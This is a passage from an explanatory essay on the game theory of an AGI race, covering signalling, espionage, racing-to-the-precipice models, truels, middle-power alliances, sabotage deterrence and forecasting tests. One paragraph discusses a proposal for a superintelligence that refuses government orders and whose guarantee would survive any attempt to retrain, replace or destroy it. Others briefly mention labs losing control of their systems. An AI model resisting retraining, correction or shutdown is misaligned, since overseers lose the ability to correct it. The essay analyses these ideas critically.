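| **B is behind** | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

B makes an offer in 62 cases and is ahead in 6 of them, so after an offer the chance that B is ahead falls to about 10%. B stays silent in 38 cases and is ahead in 24 of them, so after silence the chance rises to about 63%. This method of updating a belief is called Bayes' rule.

B reveals something whether it makes an offer or stays silent. If an offer makes A less suspicious, silence must make A more suspicious, because A's two possible levels of suspicion, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the original 30%. To reveal nothing, B would have to make offers equally often whether it was ahead or behind.

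The difference between 10% and 63% can change what A does. Suppose A can make B one final proposal for dividing a prize worth 100. If B refuses, they fight, which costs each of them 15. B would win 20% of the time if it is behind and 60% if it is ahead, so it expects 5 from a fight if behind and 45 if ahead. A can offer B 45, which B will accept either way, and keep 55. Or A can offer only 5 and keep 95 if B is behind, but if B is ahead it will fight, and A can expect only 25.

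If A keeps its original estimate of a 30% chance that B is ahead, the low offer is worth 74 to A on average, so A makes it and runs a 30% risk of a fight. A should switch to the generous offer only if it thinks B is more than 57% likely to be ahead. An offer of an alliance leaves A's estimate well below that cutoff, while silence raises it above.

B can work this out too. If B is behind, silence would get it 45 instead of 5, so it might stop proposing alliances. If A expects B to propose alliances only half the time when it is behind, silence raises the chance that B is ahead to just 41%, and A goes back to the low offer. A can therefore rely on the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 only if B has no reason to change its behaviour once it knows how A will interpret it.

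B has the opposite temptation if it fears an attack. Suppose A will strike if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to be ahead. B could then hide a lead by offering an alliance. If B makes offers 80% of the time when it is behind, it can make them up to 47% of the time when it is ahead, and A still won't strike after an offer.

### Why not simply ask?

Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. In one of his examples, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. Each is sure it would win, so each insists on at least $80 and no deal is possible. But rational leaders should realise that the other side's confidence might rest on something they do not know. If they compared their information, they could agree on the odds and find a settlement that both preferred to war.

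Private information therefore explains a war only if something also stops the two sides from sharing it. Fearon argues that each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. To win concessions or deter a challenge, a state may exaggerate its strength or resolve. It may also conceal its strength, because revealing that strength would make the state more vulnerable, spoil a first strike or make it look like the aggressor. The Germans would have had these reasons to doubt any answer they received.

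Cheap talk consists of statements that people can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information if the two sides' interests overlap. The better-informed side reveals only a range containing the truth, and that range can be narrower when the two sides' goals are closer.

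Suppose B's progress is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A will make concessions equal to its best estimate of B's progress, and B wants concessions 10 points higher than its true progress would earn. A cannot trust exact figures, since B would add 10 to each. But A can believe B if B reports only whether its progress is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). A responds to "low" with concessions of 15 and to "high" with 65, the middle of each range. If B's progress is exactly 30, it wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If its progress is 20, it wants 30, so it prefers 15 to 65 and honestly reports "low".

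If B wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, it could credibly tell A which of five ranges it was in. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, A should ignore everything it said. A should also ignore B if B always wants as much as it can get, as in the division of the prize, because B would claim to be ahead whether or not it was. This prediction fits the experiment in which victorious allies' public promises to share did little to prevent fights.

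Rivals can still usefully warn each other about shared dangers. If one laboratory tells another that a training method produced a system it could not control, the warning may be credible because both want to avoid the same accident. It would be less credible if the method were also the second laboratory's best chance of catching up.

### Signals that cost something

An action can be more convincing than a statement if a lying faction would lose too much by taking it. Giving a hostage can be such a signal. Suppose B wants A to believe that it will share AGI, and offers to put half of its data centres on A's territory. B would lose 10 if it intends to share, mostly through inconvenience, and 60 if it is planning a betrayal and expects to lose the data centres. If A's trust is worth 30 to an honest partner and 50 to a traitor, only the honest partner will make the offer, so A can believe it.

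With AGI, however, trust may be worth far more to a traitor than to an honest partner. If winning A's trust allowed B to take a prize worth 100, a treacherous B would give up the 60 as well, and A could no longer learn anything from the offer. To be credible, a signal must require the sender to give up more than it could gain by lying.

In practice, factions combine cheap talk with costly signals. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) models a sender who can use both. For example, a laboratory can issue a press release about its progress and also let outsiders test its system, which makes an exaggerated claim much harder to sustain.

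### When silence works

If factions can prove their strength, a weak one might seem unable to hide its weakness. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this research to 1981 studies by Grossman and Milgrom of people who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose B's strength is 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely, and B wants to look as strong as possible. If B never showed any evidence, A would assume the average, 60. B would do better by proving its strength if it were at 80 or 100, so A should conclude that a silent B is at 20, 40 or 60, with an average of 40. But then B would also prove its strength at 60, which lowers the average for silence to 30. B would then do the same at 40, and only at 20 would it have nothing to gain. Silence unravels in this way until A can infer that a silent B is at 20.

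This argument fails if B might have no evidence to show. If there is an even chance that no test exists that A would accept, A cannot tell whether a silent B is weak or just unable to prove its strength. A therefore estimates a silent B's strength at about 51, and a B at 20 or 40 can stay silent and get the same estimate as one with no proof.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure harms the faction that discloses. A laboratory that demonstrates a new capability may reveal how it works and help its rivals. If a faction loses the equivalent of 25 points by disclosing, those at 80 and 100 still disclose, but one at 60 would be left with 35. It does better to stay silent, like the factions at 20 and 40, because A then assumes it is at 40, the average of the three.

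A faction that wants to look weak, perhaps to avoid provoking an alliance against it, benefits because weakness is hard to prove. A faction can prove that it owns a powerful system by demonstrating it, but it can hardly prove that it has no better one in a secret laboratory. Rivals therefore cannot conclude much from the absence of such proof, so in a struggle for AGI, hidden strength is harder to rule out than hidden weakness.

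### What is a spy worth?

A could also spy on B to learn about its progress. Suppose the spy's report on whether B is ahead is correct 80% of the time. A report that B is behind lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is ahead to 10%, as the offer of an alliance did earlier. A report that B is ahead raises it to 63%, as silence did. A therefore learned as much from B's behaviour as it would from this spy.

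| A's information about B | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spy | 74.0 | 17.0 | 30% |
| A spy who is right 80% of the time | 75.6 | 22.6 | 6% |
| A spy who is always right | 83.0 | 17.0 | 0% |

These figures use the same division of a prize worth 100. The unreliable spy prevents most fights, but B gets most of the benefit, because the spy sometimes mistakes a weak B for a strong one and A gives B 45 instead of 5. A perfect spy prevents every fight, and A gets all of the gain. B might therefore tolerate some espionage and try only to keep it from becoming too accurate. B would also be tempted to fake evidence of progress for the spy to find.

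If A has a good spy and makes generous offers exactly when B is ahead, B will eventually realise that A can see inside its programme. A can protect its source by sometimes acting as if it knew nothing, but it then loses some of the spy's value.

In a 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues review several models of secret weapons programmes. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, a strong state receives unreliable intelligence about a weaker state that is arming. How soon the strong state thinks the programme will finish is the best predictor of preventive war, better than whether the programme exists. For AGI, this would make it especially dangerous to misjudge how soon a rival will finish. In Meirowitz and Sartori's 2008 model, states prefer to keep their capabilities secret because it gets them better bargains, even though secrecy makes war more likely.

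### Racing to the precipice

In those bargaining models, the danger is a war that better information could prevent. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential model of an AI race, concludes that when the danger is the technology itself, information can increase that danger.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

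When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Dropping all safety precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a big advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

The teams choose their safety levels once, under one of three conditions. In the formulas, n is the number of teams, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the best two teams. Any result above 1 means full safety.

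| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) |
| Only its own capability | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e |

The formula for complete ignorance comes from balancing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives the formula in the table.

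A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is, because it is already likely to win and wants its AI to work. When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between teams matters. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead risks being overtaken if it chooses a safety level above 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, and would do so because a small chance of success is better for that team than losing. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could overtake only by dropping its own safety to zero, and its AI would certainly fail.

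For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Range of capabilities | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

In the third row, if the teams' capabilities are 3.6 and 3.5 and each knows only its own, both feel strong and take full precautions. If they know both figures, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. Knowing each other's progress can also reduce the risk. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, a leader that knows only its own chooses a safety level of 0.75, while a leader that can see how far ahead it is takes no risk.

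The harmful case is more common. When teams know only their own capability, a disaster is possible only if both are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. When they know everyone's, a disaster is possible whenever the gap between them is less than 1, even if both are strong. A gap that small occurs 44% of the time. If capability can range up to 10, these figures fall to 4% and 19%.

Less enmity can reverse the result. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 4, the three probabilities rise to 20%, 33% and 45%. But if capabilities run from 0 to 10 and teams know only their own, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to have low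 capability.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They admit that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. In 2013, they also thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Laboratories that constantly measure their own systems are now further from complete ignorance and would find it difficult to return to it.

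### What if the best team can lose?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so when two teams are level, even the slightest cut in safety turns an even chance into certain victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states in which safety, capability and enmity work as before, but the state with the lower score can win by luck. The higher a parameter called decisiveness, the less luck matters. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% when decisiveness is 10, but only to 55% when it is 2.

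Luck weakens the main argument for secrecy. States that discover they are close in capability still cut corners, but they do it less because they gain less by it. States that discover they are far apart still relax. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. A decisiveness of 6 is quite high, since a state whose score is half a point higher would win about 95% of the time. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

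Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their fission discoveries. As the estimates converged and a bomb began to look achievable, American scientists became more secretive and the government spent far more to speed up the work. If AGI follows the same path, openness about progress could grow more dangerous as AGI gets closer.

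Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the United States would give up. But he offered no proof, and the Americans, who already suspected they were behind, built missiles faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union also launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, a public demonstration of its progress, but it was only slightly ahead. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

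South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and had six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but they are few and differ in many other ways. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, could hardly have joined a nuclear race even if they had known about the programme.

Better information might also have prevented some of the race to build the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

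### Hidden progress and shared progress

A state in these two models sets its safety level once and cannot react to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time and find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of their model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed period before it becomes visible, earns money and creates danger. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race throughout this period before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing too, but the cheat will keep the lead it has gained.

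How much this matters depends on the risk of disaster. In their earlier example, racing and pacing were both equilibria when the hazard was between 0.5 and 1.0. With a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, their formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can remain an equilibrium. One unit of delay is the time two racing firms would take to multiply their profits by 2.72.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which firms can keep pacing |
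|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, because pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any delay |

At low risk, firms gain more from racing than from pacing, so quick detection makes no difference. At high risk, moving ahead of the safety threshold is so dangerous that a firm would not cheat even if nobody could see it. Quick detection matters only at intermediate risk, where firms hold back for fear of starting a race. Even high risk does not guarantee restraint, however, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium whenever detection is delayed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting an "embedded evaluator", an outside body such as the testing organisation METR that follows their internal research.

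Gan goes much further and considers laboratories that publish all their capability findings immediately. Every laboratory then works from the same frontier, so none can improve its odds of winning the prize by moving faster. If one of three laboratories does more research, it brings AGI closer for all three and raises their shared danger in the same proportion. It therefore weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit of arriving sooner, as it would under a common rule. In Gan's model, the laboratories slow down to the pace that such a rule would set.

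This result holds only if laboratories publish all their findings immediately. A laboratory gains a head start if it delays publishing a discovery or keeps any research to itself. Gan does not claim that laboratories would stay open without enforcement, and a single laboratory could gain by reading everyone else's findings while withholding its own. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

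The four models disagree about openness largely because they mean different things by it:

| Model | What becomes known | What factions can do next | Effect of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's capability | Choose safety once | More dangerous if enmity is high |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each state's capability | Choose safety once | Safer unless small leads nearly decide the race |
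| Fudenberg and Koh | Whether a rival has sped up | Race in response | Makes pacing easier at intermediate risk |
| Gan | The discoveries themselves | Use them | Ends the race among those who publish |

A faction that knows a rival is close can see how much it could gain by cutting corners. If it knows the rival has broken an agreement, it can punish the rival, and if it has the rival's discoveries, the gap between them disappears. An inspector could therefore make a race more dangerous by telling two governments with no agreement that they were only weeks apart. If the governments had already agreed on a pace, the inspector might enable them to keep to it.

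*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard, in exchange, agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, so the leader can get the laggard to hold back without publishing the work that keeps it ahead.

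## What can factions do that cannot win the race?

The laggard in that pact can bargain because it might still catch up. Most states and companies have no realistic chance of building AGI first, but they can still influence who does and on what terms. A puzzle about a three-way duel, or truel, shows that the weakest party can sometimes come out ahead.

### The weakest of three shooters

A, B and C take turns shooting at each other until only one is left. C goes first, then B, then A. A hits every time, B two times in three and C one time in three. Where should C aim?

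C should miss on purpose, according to a solution from David Silverman's 1971 book *Your Move*, which the website Futility Closet (2010) reproduces. C has three possibilities to compare:

1. If C hits B, A shoots next and cannot miss, so C dies.
2. If C hits A, B has the first shot in a duel with C, and C survives with probability 1/7.
3. If C misses, B fires at A, because A would otherwise shoot B as the more dangerous opponent. B hits with probability 2/3, and C then has the first shot in a duel with B, which it wins with probability 3/7. If B misses, A shoots B, and C gets one shot at A, with a 1/3 chance of hitting.

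In the duel, C either hits at once (1/3) or gets another turn if both miss (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). Its chance of winning is therefore 1/3 divided by 1 − 2/9, or 3/7. By missing on purpose, C survives with probability (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%. B has to hit A and then win the duel, which gives it 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63. A survives only if both B and C miss it, with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63. If C tried to hit A instead, its chance would drop to 31%.

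A does worst because it is the best shot, and each of the others gains most by removing the opponent most likely to kill it later. Amengual and Toral measure this effect in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* for shooters who hit 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, with the next shooter chosen at random. When they all pick their targets at random, the best shot survives 43% of the time and the worst 22%. When they all aim at their strongest opponent, the best shot survives 29% of the time and the worst 36%. In their simulations with four players, the best shots were the most likely to die first.

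But small changes in the rules can reverse the order of survival. The table shows the original three shooters, each using its best strategy:

| Rule | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| C fires first, then B, then A | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| A fires first | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Chance decides who fires next | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| C fires first, and anyone who hits fires again at once | 22% | 57% | 21% |

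The last rule most resembles a race for AGI, since a faction that had defeated its main rival would not wait for C to take a turn. Under that rule, C should aim at A, because missing on purpose would cut its chance of survival from 21% to 10%. Standing aside helps a weak faction only if the winner of the fight between its stronger rivals is still vulnerable afterwards.

Being weak also helps only if the stronger players fight each other. Shubik, who named the truel, argued that a weak country can benefit from standing between two stronger ones in conflict. But *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium in which the two stronger players, A and B, don't shoot. Everyone gets nothing if nobody ever shoots, so C, the weakest, has to shoot at someone. Sometimes it shoots at B, and A becomes the most likely survivor. This equilibrium requires A and B to move before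 C, and the usual equilibrium, in which A and B shoot at each other, is also possible.

*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) studies three perfect shots who want to survive and, after that, to have as few surviving rivals as possible. It is never an equilibrium in these games for all three to hold fire. When all three act at the same moment, an agreement not to shoot can be stable, but only if somebody can enforce it.

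### Joining the likely winner

A weak faction that cannot count on its rivals to destroy each other might ally with one of them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager" when the faction is a middle power, a state with a substantial economy but little hope of building superintelligence itself. The middle power supports a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. The wager can succeed only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse against anything the superpower chose to do.

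Suppose C would get 60 if it joined a patron that won, and 10 if the patron's rival won. If C stayed neutral, it would get 40 whichever of them won. C should join if the patron has more than a 60% chance of winning. If joining doesn't change the risks of war and loss of control, those risks don't affect this cutoff, because they reduce the value of both choices in the same proportion.

The patron's behaviour after victory matters much more because of the commitment problem. If there is an even chance that the patron would give C only 10 instead of 60, C can expect 35 from a victorious patron and should stay neutral even if the patron is certain to win.

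The research organisation Forethought therefore advises middle powers to bargain for as much as they can while the United States still needs them to beat China. These countries supply chips and chipmaking equipment, diplomatic support and military help. In return, they should insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres, invest in the leading AI companies and use AI widely, so that cutting off their access would do more harm to the United States.

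The plan also requires a credible alternative partner, which in practice means China. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the United States, and a group of middle powers can raise the American chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If the group withdrew its support, the United States would lose 5 in expected value. If the group supported China instead and lowered the American chance to 45%, the loss would be 10, so the threat to switch sides doubles what the United States should be willing to give for the group's support. But if the American lead grows until switching sides would change the American chance by only 2 percentage points, the group can demand at most 2.

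Forethought admits that threatening to sell chips to China instead of the United States is far outside what governments would consider today. The threat is also not credible unless a middle power would be better off siding with China than remaining an American ally without access to frontier AI.

To stop the United States from going back on the deal, allies could demand kill switches on American data centres. Forethought's second safeguard is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help any government crush the middle powers. The United States could still grow rich, and might accept this limit in return for cooperation and safety from attack. However, a real guarantee would have to survive any attempt to retrain the system, replace it or destroy its data centres, so the United States would have to hand over political and military power to an AI permanently. Outsiders would also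 struggle to verify the guarantee, because they would need to know both how the developers trained the system and who would win if the government tried to overpower it.

### Blocking the race

The researchers who named the Vassal's Wager also propose that middle powers try to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members of their agreement would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country carried out forbidden research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

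The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Early signatories would therefore not have to confront a superpower alone. The European Union, Japan and South Korea together produce about a fifth of world output but have only about 8% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

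A superpower could try to buy members off. In an invented example, each middle power has 4% of world output, so the pact needs five members to stay in force. An active pact is worth 11 to every middle power, including those outside it, and membership costs 3. If there are exactly five members, one that leaves ends the pact and takes a net loss of 8. A superpower can therefore end the pact by offering one member 9 to leave.

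Having more members than necessary creates a different problem. If there are eight, any one of them can leave, save the 3 and still enjoy the protection, so a superpower doesn't need to bribe it. The pact's trade restrictions discourage this. If outsiders lose 12 in trade, a member that leaves alone is 9 worse off. A superpower would have to persuade four members to leave, and each would lose 8 when the pact collapsed, so the bribes would have to total at least 32. A superpower that gained only 30 from ending the pact would not offer that much. A blocking coalition therefore needs both extra members and a penalty for leaving, whereas Riker expected coalitions to be no larger than necessary.

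A superpower that expected to win the whole prize of 100 could easily give up 32, though. The proposal calls for the coalition to form early because even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach. Small bribes might also be enough if the recipients underestimated the danger. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the leading state pacifies the other nuclear powers with token concessions. They refrain from serious sabotage, and the leader secretly continues until it has a decisive strategic advantage.

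The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, wants the superpowers to lead the coalition themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

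Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs above 10²² would require approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let developers do more with the same chips.

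Under a moratorium, the United States would give up its lead, and both countries would have to admit inspectors. Rendall and colleagues accept that a moratorium is appealing and would be difficult, but they ask whether anyone could verify one and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will does not yet exist.

MIRI argues that a coalition doesn't need every country to join if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Sanctions would come first, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also recognises a right, if other methods fail, to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

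MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might accept such an intrusive agreement by comparing it to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These alliances could be extremely expensive. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output.

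These cases show that a common threat can unite bitter rivals, but not how often a threat is enough, because MIRI selected cases in which coalitions formed. In most of them, the danger was a visible army. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, whereas a coalition against superintelligence would have to form before an equivalent disaster. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less clear danger than a hostile state and may not look like an external threat. Some governments would see it as a prize, which makes them easier to buy off than a country under invasion.

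MIRI also notes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The Chinese civil war, for example, resumed after Japan's defeat. An agreement to halt AI might have to last for decades while safety research caught up. It would be under the greatest strain if a member believed it had solved the safety problem and could build superintelligence alone.

### Threatening sabotage

A faction that cannot win might instead threaten to sabotage any project that is close to winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that the superpowers will end up in a standoff of this kind, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it would have the others at its mercy, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them too, so the others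 have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. MAIM differs from the mutual sabotage in Root's model because the threat is supposed to make most attacks unnecessary.

The attacks could range from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, such a regime may emerge by default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it.

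An example with invented numbers shows how demanding these conditions are. A and B each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, so each expects 50 on average. A could spend 10 on a dash for superintelligence. If B stopped the dash, both would return to even odds. Otherwise A would win the whole prize, a gain of 50. A will therefore try unless B has at least an 80% chance of stopping it.

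B can launch a cyberattack that has a 60% chance of stopping A's dash. The attack lowers B's own payoff by 5 but prevents an expected loss of 30, so the threat is credible. A single attack would not deter A, which would still expect to gain 10 from a dash. If B can attack twice, the chance of stopping the dash rises to 84%, and A is better off holding back. But if B would notice only 90% of dashes, that chance falls to 76%, and A dashes.

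B also has to decide what counts as a dash. Suppose A advances in 25 small steps, each of which lowers B's odds by 2 percentage points. Stopping any one step would be worth at most 2 to B, less than B would lose by attacking, so B might let every step pass until it had no chance left. A clear red line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would give B a reason to treat a small violation as serious. Without one, B could also attack many projects that were no threat, because sabotage has so little downside for B that it is worthwhile once B thinks a dash is more than 17% likely.

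Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for deterrence because it slows both sides down, while a race speeds them up. They worry most that AI projects could become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

In the example, suppose better security cuts the success rate of a cyberattack to 5%, so B no longer attempts one. A missile strike would work 90% of the time, but it carries a 30% chance of a war in which B would lose 200. If B would get nothing after losing the race, its expected gain from striking is 45 and its expected loss from war is 60, so the threat is a bluff. If B expects defeat to mean conquest or extinction, which it values at −100, an even chance of winning is worth 0 to it. The expected gain from striking is then 90, which exceeds the expected loss of 60, so B will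 strike. Missiles are therefore a credible deterrent only for a faction that fears defeat enough to risk a war, and a misunderstanding could start one.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also argues that the visibility MAIM requires is dangerous, because laggards that can see the leader gaining a permanent lead have a motive for preventive war. The leader could avoid an attack by stopping, as MAIM's supporters expect, but it may keep going if it doubts the threat or fears that a rival would use the pause to overtake it. In *The Coalition*, MIRI also objects that some powerful actors want superintelligence so much that no threat would deter them.

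Sabotage can also expose a middle power to the winner's revenge while helping everyone else. A middle power would rather leave the attack to the leader's strongest rival, as C does in the original truel. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that even under a successful standoff between the superpowers, states might still build misaligned systems.

### What are states doing?

Much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada have so far left their options open, according to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*. The United Arab Emirates has joined the American side. It gave up on full technological independence and used its money and energy supplies to obtain access to advanced models and a place in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The United States still wants Emirati investment, so this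 example supports Forethought's advice about timing but doesn't show how a patron would behave after winning.

Access can disappear even earlier. In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

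The United States has gathered its supporters in Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in June despite France's initial opposition. China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan joined both groups.

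Washington may not tolerate that for long. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. If enforced, the rule would weaken the threat to turn to China, which Forethought's plan relies on. Brookings points out that the wording never mentions China and could cover a group of middle powers alone. In the earlier example with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, A had the same interest in keeping B and C from forming a reliable alliance.

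Brookings wants middle powers to build such a group anyway, while continuing to work with Pax Silica where their interests coincide. Members would pool computing power, research and data, and their governments would commit to buying one another's AI systems for hospitals, power grids and railways. Only countries that kept contributing could use the shared resources, which would give members a reason not to defect. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

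The middle powers' strongest asset is the memory chips and production equipment that Europe, Japan and South Korea make and the American AI industry cannot do without. Brookings and Forethought disagree about how to use it. Forethought would have these countries threaten to sell the chips and equipment to China. Brookings warns against using them for pressure, because the United States could restrict access to advanced chips or reconsider its security commitments in response. Which advice is better depends on who could hold out longer in a confrontation, and Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection.

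The proposed group would also start far behind. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the EU's latest tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings proposes as the group's first joint venture, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American export controls. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the question of whether technological independence is unattainable for middle powers if frontier models keep needing so much money and energy.

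Government purchasing may offer more leverage, since public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year. Europe used joint orders to build up the aircraft maker Airbus, with a company responsible for delivery and customers committed to buying. Its cloud-computing project Gaia-X had neither and never produced a serious competitor to the American firms. An AI equivalent of Airbus would aim to make its members less dependent on the superpowers, but it would do little to stop either superpower from building superintelligence.

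## How well have such predictions held up?

The advice to middle powers and the plans for a coalition against superintelligence both rest on predictions about how other factions would respond. These predictions can't be tested against a past struggle for AGI, because there hasn't been one. But researchers have tested how well game theorists predict other conflicts, compared theories of alliances with real governments, and had people and language models act out simplified AI races.

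### Forecasting real disputes

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, looked for evidence that game theory could predict real conflicts and found very little. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he describes writing to 474 addresses he had used to recruit game theorists. He got 18 responses, some of them automatic, and none contained substantive evidence.

Green ran a test using short descriptions of six real disputes, each with a list of decisions that might have ended it. He wrote two of the descriptions and took the other four from earlier research by another forecasting specialist, J. Scott Armstrong. Twenty-one game theorists picked the decision they thought most likely, as did students who relied on their own judgement. Other groups, also mostly students, acted out the disputes. Each person played someone involved, the group negotiated for up to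 an hour or so, and Green treated its decision as its forecast.

The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided students 28%. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time. The game theorists' apparent advantage over the students came almost entirely from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The game theorists were right 84% of the time on that case. On the other five disputes, they were right 28% of the time and the students 27%.

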